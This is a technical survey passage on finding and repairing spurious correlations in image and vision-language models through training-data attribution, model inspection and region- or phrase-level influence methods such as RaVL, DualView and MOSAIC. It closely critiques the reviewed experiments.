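Many attribution methods compare the gradients of a test example with those of the training examples. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the table of these comparisons for the model's output f, $K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$. *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* (Shubham, Sastry and Ap, 2026) found that scores built on the NTK can themselves follow spurious features. Shubham, Sastry and Ap had presented their attribution method at a 2025 workshop as *Text‑Guided Data Attribution*.

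A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose each picture is described by two numbers, ±1 for the animal and ±3 for the background, which is larger because the background is easier to detect. A cow on grass is (1, 3), a cow on sand (1, −3) and a camel on grass (−1, 3). The gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its weights is the input, so the kernel gives 1 − 9 = −8 for the two cows and −1 + 9 = 8 for the cow and the camel on grass. By this measure, the cow on grass is similar to the camel on grass and dissimilar to the other cow. TRAK's matrix inverse should offset some of the difference in strength between the features, but simpler comparisons such as TracIn lack this correction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links shortcuts to the strongest components of this kernel.

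*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives related evidence about scores that measure how difficult an image is. The outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds settled much faster for backgrounds alone than for birds alone. Removing the backgrounds substantially changed the images' EL2N scores, a common measure of difficulty. The paper also shows pairs of images that ResNet or CLIP treated as similar because of their backgrounds, although the birds were quite different. These pairs are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

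Their theorem, for an idealised network with two classes, gives a condition for it:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label. If the condition holds, then early in training the images whose cue agrees with the label have an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. The other images have an expected loss above log 2, however clear the real feature is. For the condition to hold, the background only has to be about 6% stronger than the animal if 97% of images agree, but five times as strong if 60% agree.

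This makes it dangerous to delete images based on a ranking alone. A developer who removes the images with the highest loss, assuming they are mislabeled, may delete the cows on beaches and strengthen the shortcut. The same can happen if she ranks images by their influence on the prediction for a cow on grass, as in the model with ten photographs. Both rankings may describe the model correctly, but the model's dependence on grass determines which images look harmful.

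Shubham and colleagues therefore add a text description of the bias. They extract it from annotations of a small validation set, which come from metadata or, when there is none, from a VLM. They then delete training images that both match this description and have harmful attribution scores, and retrain the model, which is separate from the VLM. In their tests, this gave better average and worst-group accuracy than existing attribution-based methods.

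The description keeps the method from deleting images that look harmful but are unrelated to the suspected cue. But it can only include what the VLM detects, which probably excludes traces such as JPEG compression. The VLM may also have learned the same correlation and treat grass as an ordinary part of a cow photograph. If the description already picks out most of the right images, a successful repair is weak evidence that the attribution scores helped. Deleting the same number of images using the description alone, then comparing the results, would show how much the scores add.

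### Coloured patches in skin images

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) used a VLM's concepts instead of influence scores to find the images to delete. Many benign skin lesions in the ISIC archive have a coloured calibration patch beside them, so a classifier may learn that a patch means "benign" and miss a cancer. The paper trained Qwen3-VL on pictures of plants and animals to propose phrases that help CLIP tell one picture from another. The model had not been told about the patches, but it still described the skin images with phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

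The classifier was a linear probe that took CLIP's similarities between an image and the phrases as inputs. Xiang and colleagues grouped the phrases into clusters and kept the ten that best identified pictures from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. This step used labels for which images came from SONIC, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can choose the right cue by itself. They then removed the 6,463 images that matched these clusters most strongly and retrained the probe. The filter had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%.

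Researchers tested the probes by inserting a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the probe had classified correctly. Before the deletion, the patch made the probe call 74.9% of these lesions benign. After the deletion and retraining, it still did so for 59.9%.

One likely reason is that the filter missed some patches. If its precision and recall apply to the 6,463 deleted images, about 6,170 of them had patches and about 1,230 other patched images stayed in the training set. The lesions in those remaining images were also benign, so a patch still predicted "benign", but in fewer images. Inserting a patch also changes CLIP's representation of the whole image, which could cause errors even in a probe trained without any patched images. Inserting a neutral object of the same size would help measure this effect.

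The 15-point improvement is uncertain as well. Nearly all the deleted images were benign, so the new probe may classify more lesions as malignant, with or without a patch. Xiang and colleagues don't report a comparison with deleting the same number of benign images at random, or the probes' ordinary accuracy. They also calculated each probe's error rate only on the images it had classified correctly without a patch. Suppose that out of 1,000 malignant lesions, the original probe recognises 800 without a patch and the new one 500. With error rates of 74.9% and 59.9%, each would recognise about 200 once a patch is added, so the new probe would detect no more malignant lesions than the original.

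### Deletion and its alternatives

If a dataset has 2,000 cow photographs, 1,940 on grass and 60 elsewhere, making the two groups equal by random deletion leaves 120 photographs. Reweighting keeps all 2,000 but counts each of the 60 about 32 times, so the model may memorise them. Adding counterexamples requires 1,880 new photographs of cows away from grass, and the dataset may also need more photographs of grass without cows.

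The next table gives balanced accuracy in percent for three of these options in Jain and colleagues' experiments. In group-balanced batches, each group appears equally often, which has much the same effect as reweighting.

| Training data | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 78.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| D3M deletion | 81.1 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 81.5 |
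| Equal-sized groups | 77.6 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| Group-balanced batches | 80.7 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 78.6 |

Random deletion lowered the MultiNLI score by seven points, as it discarded a lot of useful data. It did surprisingly well on Waterbirds with only 224 training images (four groups of 56), but that network was already pretrained on ImageNet. Fazla and Hashemi also selected a small subset of Waterbirds, 10% of the training data, and improved a standard model's worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. They first estimated the difficulty of the real and spurious features separately so that the background wouldn't dominate the ranking.

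Balanced accuracy counts rare and common groups equally, so it can rise even when a repair makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. If a repair lowers accuracy for cows on grass from 95% to 92% and raises it for cows elsewhere from 60% to 80%, balanced accuracy improves by 8.5 points. But on a test set where 97% of cows stand on grass, overall accuracy falls from 93.95% to 91.64%. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model and which mistakes do the most harm.

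Deletion can also harm the groups it is meant to help. Jain and colleagues removed five types of face from CelebA-Age, including every face labelled both "young" and "grey hair". Many of those labels were wrong, but the other pictures showed young people who do have grey hair, and the retrained model had no examples of them to learn from. Correcting the labels would have kept those pictures in the training data.

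Reweighting preserves rare examples and doesn't always need group labels. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) infers groups from a model's behaviour early in training and samples the small ones more often. For models with a text encoder, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) removes class information from image features, uses what remains to infer the groups, and fine-tunes less than 0.01% of the parameters. Fine-tuning so few parameters is far more practical for a large VLM than retraining it.

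New counterexamples add information that deletion and reweighting can't, but they have to be varied enough. Qu and Xie's edited photographs helped CLIP mainly on similar edits. Fine-tuning VLMs on SpuriVerse, a benchmark of spurious correlations, also adds counterexamples. If all the new pictures come from an image generator, the model may learn to use the generator's artifacts as a new shortcut.

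Developers can also edit the model's representation instead of changing the training data. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's image vectors into 50 concepts and removed those associated with backgrounds, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. Because this repair didn't change the training images, it provides no evidence about which of them taught CLIP to rely on backgrounds.

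## Finding shortcuts from the model alone, late 2024 onward

Developers often keep a model's training data private, and a correlation in a public dataset does harm only if the model relies on it. Since late 2024, researchers have therefore also studied trained models directly to find the cues the models rely on. Their methods need test images, and sometimes class labels, but not the training data.

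### Clustering the regions behind mistakes

Varma and colleagues designed RaVL for CLIP-style models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. It needs test images with class labels, but users don't have to label the cues or suspect one in advance. RaVL divides each image into regions, computes a vector for each region with the model's encoder, and clusters similar vectors. In a set of animal photographs, one cluster might contain flowers and another butterfly wings.

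RaVL then checks whether a cluster contributes to mistakes. It looks at classes that the model recognises less well when the cluster is present, and takes the misclassified images that contain it. In each image, it finds the region that best matches the wrong class name. The cluster's influence score is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster. If the model calls 20 beetles butterflies, and the region most similar to "butterfly" is a flower in 15 of them, the flower cluster scores 0.75. RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25 and ranks the rest by

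$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\big|p^{y}_{\text{in}}-p^{y}_{\text{out}}\big|,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n^{y}_{\text{in}},n^{y}_{\text{out}})}{n^{y}_{\text{in}}+n^{y}_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $p^{y}_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy on the $n^{y}_{\text{in}}$ images of class y that contain the cluster, and $p^{y}_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy on the $n^{y}_{\text{out}}$ images that don't. Suppose the model recognises 95% of 80 butterfly images with flowers and 50% of 20 without. The weight is 0.4, so butterflies contribute 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. If it recognises 40% of 50 beetle images with flowers and 80% of 50 without, beetles contribute another 0.40.

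To test RaVL, Varma and colleagues planted two kinds of cue in fine-tuning data: red rectangles in pictures of digits or clothes, and pairs of objects in MS COCO photographs. They kept 654 cases in which the model had learned the cue. On average, the cue appeared in 61.8% of the top ten regions in RaVL's highest-ranked cluster. A random ordering scored 21.2%, and all four earlier methods scored lower, so the paper's headline gain of 191% is measured against the random ordering. For the 168 strongest shortcuts, RaVL scored 91.1% and the best earlier method scored 42.0%.

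Real photographs were harder for RaVL, which scored 46.0% on them with one CLIP model, or 83.3% for the strongest shortcuts. It received the correct outlines of the objects, so the tests don't measure how well it works when it has to find the regions itself.

Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to 12 published models. A version of CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign with text. PubMedCLIP, a medical version, was 15.3 points more accurate on X-rays of enlarged hearts when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. The clips are a clear shortcut, but a sign is reasonable evidence of a restaurant.

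All 12 models had a nonzero $G_c$, which the paper treats as evidence that they had all learned spurious correlations. This is weak evidence because $G_c$ is a sum of absolute differences, so random variation alone would make it positive. The top clusters had an average $G_c$ of 9.9 on a task with 397 classes, or 0.025 per class.

RaVL can also repair a model by fine-tuning it with a different loss. It marks the regions of the fine-tuning images that belong to the suspicious cluster and infers each image's class from its caption. The new loss rewards similarity between the class name and the best-matching unmarked region, and penalises similarity between the class name and the marked regions. In the 106 real-photograph cases where RaVL identified the cue most accurately, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for standard fine-tuning. The best alternative, fine-tuning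 with upsampling, reached 37.7%, so the reported 8.2% improvement is relative and amounts to about three percentage points.

### Latents that matter more than expected

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for shortcuts in CLIP's activations instead of its mistakes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 latents on the output of the image encoder's last transformer block. Where ConceptScope used such latents to count what images contain, Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributes to the similarity y between an image x and a text t:

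$$R_k=y-y\big|_{z_k=0}\approx z_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}\;\propto\; z_k\big[\cos(d_k,t)-y\,\cos(d_k,x)\big]$$

As before, $z_k$ is the latent's strength and $d_k$ its direction, here after CLIP's final projection. The second term in the brackets is needed because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. If the image's similarity to "cow" is 0.25, a latent with a cosine of 0.20 to the text and 0.5 to the image gives 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075, so it supports the answer. A latent with the same cosine to the image but only 0.10 to the text gives −0.025. It points slightly towards "cow" but lowers the score, because adding it turns the image's vector away from the word. Under the logit lens, a common method that uses only the first cosine, both latents would count as support.

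Dreyer and colleagues propose two rules for finding unexpected latents. The first flags a latent that contributes strongly but whose most typical images match none of the expected labels. Using a latent's strength as a stand-in for its contribution, they found latents for watermarks, image captions, clip art and car logos. The second rule compares a latent's contribution with its usual contribution on real images of the class:

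$$z=\frac{R_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the grass latent adds 0.02 on average to the "cow" score of real cow photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If it adds 0.04 for an empty meadow that CLIP scores highly as a cow, z is 4, above the threshold of 3. But the rule takes its baseline from the class's own photographs. If nearly all of them show grass and the model relies on it heavily, grass may also add 0.04 to the score of an ordinary cow photograph. The meadow's z would then be 0, so this rule most easily misses the strongest shortcuts.

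Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged latents by hand and listed more than 220 failures. Some were spurious correlations, and others came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", or text in the image. CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations when it classified images using text than when the researchers trained a linear classifier on its image vectors, but it was more affected by ambiguous words and text in images.

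The researchers examined one such classifier, which used the vectors of a CLIP model for skin images to detect melanoma. Two of its most influential latents represented a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had therefore learned to treat red as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. To fix this, they added random amounts of the red direction to the vectors and trained a new classifier on them. Adding red to the images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

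### Reading a circuit from the weights

In autumn 2026, Chen, Li and Peng proposed finding shortcuts from the connections between concepts in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but approximates the computations between a vision transformer's layers. Its weights are the same for every image, so they give a connection strength $w_{s\to t}$ between any earlier feature s and later feature t. The network of these connections is the model's concept circuit.

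A large raw weight can be misleading because two features may have one even though they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues call this interference and correct for it by multiplying each weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0,\;a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

CLIP's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes fell from 60% to 22% when the ten features with the highest corrected weights were set to their average values. It fell only to 48% when the features were chosen by raw weight.

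To find shortcuts, the method looks for features that have a high weight to the target class but are rarely active on images of it. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which earlier research had also identified. These two examples come from an image classifier, not a VLM, and don't show how often the method raises false alarms. A feature and class that are rarely active together can keep a high weight after the correction only if their raw weight was very large, which can also be a sign of interference.

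The rule would also miss the cow shortcut. If 97% of cow photographs show grass, a grass feature with a high weight will also be active often, and the method classifies features with both properties as causal. Because it finds cues that are unusual for a class, it can miss the many shortcuts that are common in one.

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to repair a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. They extracted one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds, then neutralised the features that appeared in only one of the circuits. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The repair required knowing that the background was the cue, and they reported accuracy for only two of the four groups.

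### Associations in search results

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, dropped the need for a classification task. Their method examines image search, where a user types a query and the model ranks images, so there may be no right answer from which to calculate accuracy. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and properties from the captions. SPELUNKA then compares how often each property e appears in the top results and in the whole collection:

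$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person" with AIMV2, an encoder from 2024, the results over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling faces by 12.3. To check whether such associations came from the models or the collection, they repeated the search on a second set of faces. Of 15 associations, 14 went in the same direction, although some nearly disappeared. For example, one model's bias toward shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

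The captioning model makes mistakes too. If it mentions a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{observed}}]=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12 points in the same direction. However, this assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on the top results and on the rest. Suppose that 40% of faces smile in both groups, but the top results are clearer and α is 0.8 there. The captions would mention smiling in 38% of the top results and 34% of the whole collection, and SPELUNKA would report an association that doesn't exist.

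In another test, the properties SPELUNKA found predicted which images CLIP would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. But the predictor used the similarity between each image and the names of these properties. Images that match "jewelry" will tend to match related words, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the properties are spurious, a judgement Parent and colleagues leave to people.

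### Separating the background from other causes

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much of CLIP's drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal is due to the background. Their masking method, CCI, clusters the small patches that CLIP divides an image into, then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how far the similarity to a label falls. Blocking attention avoids painting over part of the picture, which can itself confuse the model. They then use a segmentation model to outline the object, and count an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most for the wrong label lie mainly outside the outline.

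CLIP misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones. By this measure, it accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates (0.466 × 7.26% − 0.321 × 6.23%). In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This correction is useful, but it probably understates CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, because a shortcut also causes errors when the cue is missing. If CLIP relies on the sky to distinguish a vulture from another large bird, it may mislabel a vulture in a tree as the other bird. The patches that led to the wrong label would then be on the bird, and CCI would count the error as a confusion between similar species, even though CLIP would have labeled the vulture correctly with sky in the picture.

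Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a test set for measuring how changes of background affect accuracy. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They also made 11 further versions of each edited image, for example with the object smaller or seen from another angle, giving 396,000 images in total. Changing the background lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes and by more than 50 points for three others. Imperfect editing may account for part of the drop.

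Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors on these pictures and 33.9% when the object was also smaller. Across the 18 CLIP-style models tested, the share for smaller objects ranged from 28.4% to 50.7%. A developer who tests only large, centred objects may therefore underestimate the problem.

### Validated shortcuts in models that write text

RaVL, CCI and the other methods above work on encoders. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected shortcuts from the errors of a VLM that generates text. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of the errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella held in visible sunshine could lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

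For each case, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without, keeping the correct answer the same. They selected the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. This tests the cue's effect directly, but with only ten images on each side, a 30-point drop is a difference of three answers. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue would show a drop at least that large by chance in about 11% of cases, so a few of the 124 cues may not actually lower accuracy.

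All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the 124 original questions. The best scored 37.9%, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Some of this gap arises because the questions were selected from ones GPT-4o got wrong, which other models probably find difficult too. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores may not apply to current ones. Warning the models about misleading cues helped, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%.

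Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on most of the cues and tested them on the rest, about 25 per run. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, new cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Original questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
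| Generated images with cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on cues it had not seen in training, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models need shortcuts to perform as well as they usually do. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The cue suggested a wrong answer in every generated training image, so a model could do well by avoiding the most obvious answer, which is usually right on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on the generated images without cues would help separate these explanations, but the comparison didn't include it.

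### What the model can't reveal about its data

When researchers changed the red tint in the melanoma images and the cues in SpuriVerse, accuracy changed, which is good evidence that the models relied on them. Such tests provide much less information about the training data. For example, the one-parameter cow model, where w is the average agreement between background and label, could be trained on either of two datasets, each with 500 cows and 500 other pictures. In the first, 30 cows stand away from grass and none of the other pictures shows grass. In the second, all the cows stand on grass and 30 of the other pictures show grass. Background and label agree in 970 images in each dataset, so w is 0.94 for both, and no test of the trained model can reveal which kind of counterexample its dataset lacked.

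Comparing models can at least narrow down the stage of training that introduced a shortcut. If RaVL finds a cue after fine-tuning but not before, the fine-tuning data are the likely source. If a linear classifier relies on a cue that has little effect on CLIP when it classifies with text, the classifier probably learned the link between cue and label from its labelled images, even though the encoder already represented the cue.

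Comparisons between pretraining datasets are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data such as DataComp-1B reduce reliance on backgrounds. Among ViT-L/14 models tested on smaller objects, backgrounds drove 30.2% of errors with DataComp-1B as training data, 35.5% with LAION-2B and 30.1% with OpenAI's data. But a smaller model trained on DataComp-1B had the highest share of all 18 models, at 50.7%.

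Some of the failures may not come from a spurious correlation in the training data. SpuriVerse includes cases where models mistake a mannequin for a real person, which could happen just because the two look alike. A search for the responsible training images might then return ordinary pictures of people, and deleting them would make the model worse.

The repairs leave the existing training images unchanged, so the next model trained on the same data may have the same shortcut.

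Attribution starts with a specific cue and test images on which that cue changes the model's answer. A developer who has the training data can use these methods to find both.

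## Linking training examples to image regions and phrases, 2025 onward

Suppose a model mistakes a horse in a meadow for a cow, and its developer uses an attribution method to rank the training images by their influence on this answer. The top-ranked images show cows in pastures, but the developer can't tell whether the animals or the grass influenced the answer. Looking at more of the ranked images wouldn't help, because nearly all cow photographs show both.

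Newer methods therefore divide a training example's score among its parts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had done this for words in text, most of which have meaning on their own. A single pixel means almost nothing, so methods for images must either produce a map that a person can interpret or first find meaningful regions and concepts.

### Heatmaps on training images

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George started from a simple attribution score, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a training image and a test image. They then took the derivative of this score with respect to the training image's pixels:

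$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big),\qquad M=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{\text{train}}}$$

S is positive if a small training step on the training image would also lower the loss on the test image. M is a map of how much S would change if each pixel in the training image changed slightly. Such maps are noisy, so the researchers averaged them over about 50 copies of the image with random noise added. The regions that stand out depend on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the person stood out when the test image showed a person, and the dog stood out when it showed a dog.

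To test the method on a shortcut, Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Ordinary input attribution highlighted the sheep in these test images and couldn't highlight the missing square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, but this is weak evidence that the model relied on it, because the training sheep had it anyway. The method's heatmaps on those training images highlighted the square more than the animal, which a ranking of training images alone wouldn't show.

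A second experiment varied the strength of the shortcut. The researchers put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps, and then added the patch to test images of ships. As the patch became more common, the model mistook more of these ships for dogs, and more of the strongest pixels in the heatmaps fell inside the patch. The result covers weaker shortcuts than the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. However, it comes from only five ships at each step, with ten training images for each ship. The increase may also have occurred partly because more of those training images had a patch at all.

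In the most direct check, on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the model on the result for a single step. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. Keeping the top 20% lowered it by 0.078, while a random 20% raised it by 0.083. So the maps found pixels that matter for such a step. But keeping the top 40% lowered the loss by only 0.052, less than keeping the top 10% did, so the masking itself probably has side effects. The model also had not trained on these images before, so the test measures what it would learn from an image next, not what it had already learned from one.

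The researchers also tried influence functions, which often returned outliers, as Barshan and colleagues had found earlier. They preferred cosine similarity partly because its top-ranked images make more sense to people. This is a weak reason, since the CLIP experiments showed that a similar image need not be influential. If an image scores high without being influential, the heatmap will show a link that doesn't exist.

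### Replacing the last layer with a support-vector machine

DualXDA, by Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, divides the score in both images, and Nolting and colleagues used it in their gorilla study. An earlier version by Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, sets out the mechanism. It keeps the network's features but replaces the last layer with a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The solution depends only on the training images on or inside the margin, so most images can have a coefficient of zero. The score for a class is

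$$s(x)=\sum_i a_i\,f_i^{\top}f_x=\sum_i\sum_k a_i\,f_{i,k}\,f_{x,k}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_x$ are the features of training image i and test image x. The coefficient $a_i$ is positive or zero for training images of the class in question and negative or zero for the others. The first sum divides the score among training images, as representer points do, and the second divides each image's share among features.

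In the earlier linear example, comparing a cow on grass with a camel on grass gave −1 + 9 = 8. If the cow is a training photograph and the camel a test photograph, the first sum shows only that the training photograph supports the answer "cow". The second sum separates the animal's −1 from the background's 9, which shows that all of the support comes from the background.

A real network's features have no such labels. DualView therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each feature's share back through the network to the pixels. At every layer, this method divides the share among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total the same. This produces heatmaps for both the training image and the test image. In one example, the model mistook a slanted 9 for a 3, and the heatmaps matched the horizontal strokes of several training 3s to parts of the 9.

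Yolcu and colleagues compared how well several methods find wrong labels and shortcuts. For the shortcut test, they made the same alteration to some training images of one class and to test images from the other classes, then kept the test images that the model now assigned to the first class. The score is the share of these test images whose top-ranked training image had the alteration. For wrong labels, a perfect score is 1.

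| Method | Wrong labels, MNIST | Shortcut, MNIST | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Shortcut, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
| Influence functions (last layer) | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Representer points | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity (approximate) | 0.108 | 0.947 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

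Influence functions were the best method for finding wrong labels but never found the shortcut, probably because they favour images with a high loss, and the alteration makes an image easy to classify. Representer points had the opposite result. Both results support the earlier warning that success with mislabelled images is weak evidence that a method can find shortcuts. The CIFAR-10 model was mostly unaffected by the alteration, which left only 72 test images, so the differences between the other three methods there may be due to chance.

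DualView ranked in the middle on both tests, but it is fast. After 42 seconds of preparation on CIFAR-10, it explained a prediction in 0.003 seconds, while influence functions took 785 seconds. But its short lists could mislead someone looking for a shortcut, because thousands of ordinary pasture photographs may lie well outside the margin and get a coefficient of zero, even though the network learned its features from them. Like representer points, the method can't trace how the earlier layers came to represent grass.

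### Shared latents for images and text

With a VLM, a developer also needs to know whether a training example affected the model through its image or its caption. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, which divides an example's influence among parts of the image and parts of the caption. MOSAIC extends a method for language models from *Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026), which splits a training example's influence among the latents of a sparse autoencoder and then among words. Kowal and colleagues had looked for the training examples that strengthen a given latent. MOSAIC instead explains a model's answer, using latents to trace how a training example affects it.

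The first step is to train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the VLM. The autoencoder has 8,192 latents, and at most 128 can be active for any one token. It uses the same dictionary for image and text tokens, so a single latent could respond to both the word "grass" and a patch of lawn. The autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's output, so everything the later layers receive has passed through the latents.

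An ordinary autoencoder's latents often respond to patches all over an image. To prevent this, MOSAIC groups neighbouring patches into regions and penalises latents that are active in many regions at once. For latent j and region m, let $e_{jm}$ be the square root of the share of the region's patches where the latent is active. One of the penalties is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}e_{jm}\Big)^2$$

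where M is the number of regions. Suppose that an image has four regions of equal size. A latent that is active on every patch of one region contributes 1²/4 = 0.25. If it is active on a quarter of the patches in each region, $e_{jm}$ is 0.5 four times, and the latent contributes 2²/4 = 1. The number of active patches is the same, but scattering them costs four times as much.

To align phrases with regions, MOSAIC's training takes the region the VLM attends to most for each phrase and makes the latents of the two more alike, relative to the other regions in the image. This can build the VLM's shortcuts into the dictionary. If the VLM attends to the grass when it processes the word "cow", the training will pull the latents for "cow" and grass together. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that attention may be a noisy guide. A final loss term discourages latents from being active together, so that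 credit for one concept isn't spread over several near copies.

### Splitting the influence of one example

MOSAIC's estimate of influence has the same form as Koh and Liang's:

$$I=-g_\star^{\top}C^{-1}g_i$$

Here $g_\star$ is the loss gradient for the answer under study, $g_i$ is the loss gradient for training example i, and C approximates the Hessian. A negative value means more weight on the example would lower the loss on the answer, so the example supports that answer.

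The gradient $g_i$ depends on the latents that are active in the training example. If $r_{tj}$ is the activation of latent j at position t, where a position is one text token or one image patch, then that latent's contribution at that position is

$$A_{tj}=r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial r_{tj}}$$

This estimates how much of the influence would disappear if the latent were inactive at a given patch or word. Summing these estimates over the patches of a region or the words of a phrase shows which parts of the training example the influence comes from.

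The estimate assumes that the influence changes linearly as the latent's activation falls to zero. In the earlier model with ten photographs, this gives the estimate the wrong sign. If grass is the only latent, and r = 1 for a photograph of a cow on grass, the gradient of that photograph's loss is 0.8r² − r = −0.2. The gradient for the cow on the beach was 1.8, so the influence is −1.8 × (−0.2) = +0.36. The photograph therefore raises the loss on the beach cow, entirely through grass. But the slope of 0.8r² − r at r = 1 is +0.6, so the estimate is −1.8 × 0.6 = −1.08, which would mean that grass lowered the loss.

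The error may be smaller in a large model, which spreads its answer over many latents. This may not hold for a strong shortcut, where one latent has a large effect. MOSAIC's tests don't measure this error because they switch latents off while the model produces an answer, not in the training examples.

### EK-FAC

The part of the model above the autoencoder has about 600 million parameters, far too many to compute an exact curvature matrix. MOSAIC approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. For a layer with inputs u and output gradients δ, EK-FAC computes two matrices, the averages of $uu^{\top}$ and $\delta\delta^{\top}$. If the layer has 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, these matrices have about 8.4 million entries together, compared with 17.6 trillion for the layer's full curvature matrix.

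The eigenvectors of the two matrices give a set of directions in which the layer's weights can change. If V is the layer's gradient, arranged as a matrix, the approximation is

$$C^{-1}V\approx Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top}$$

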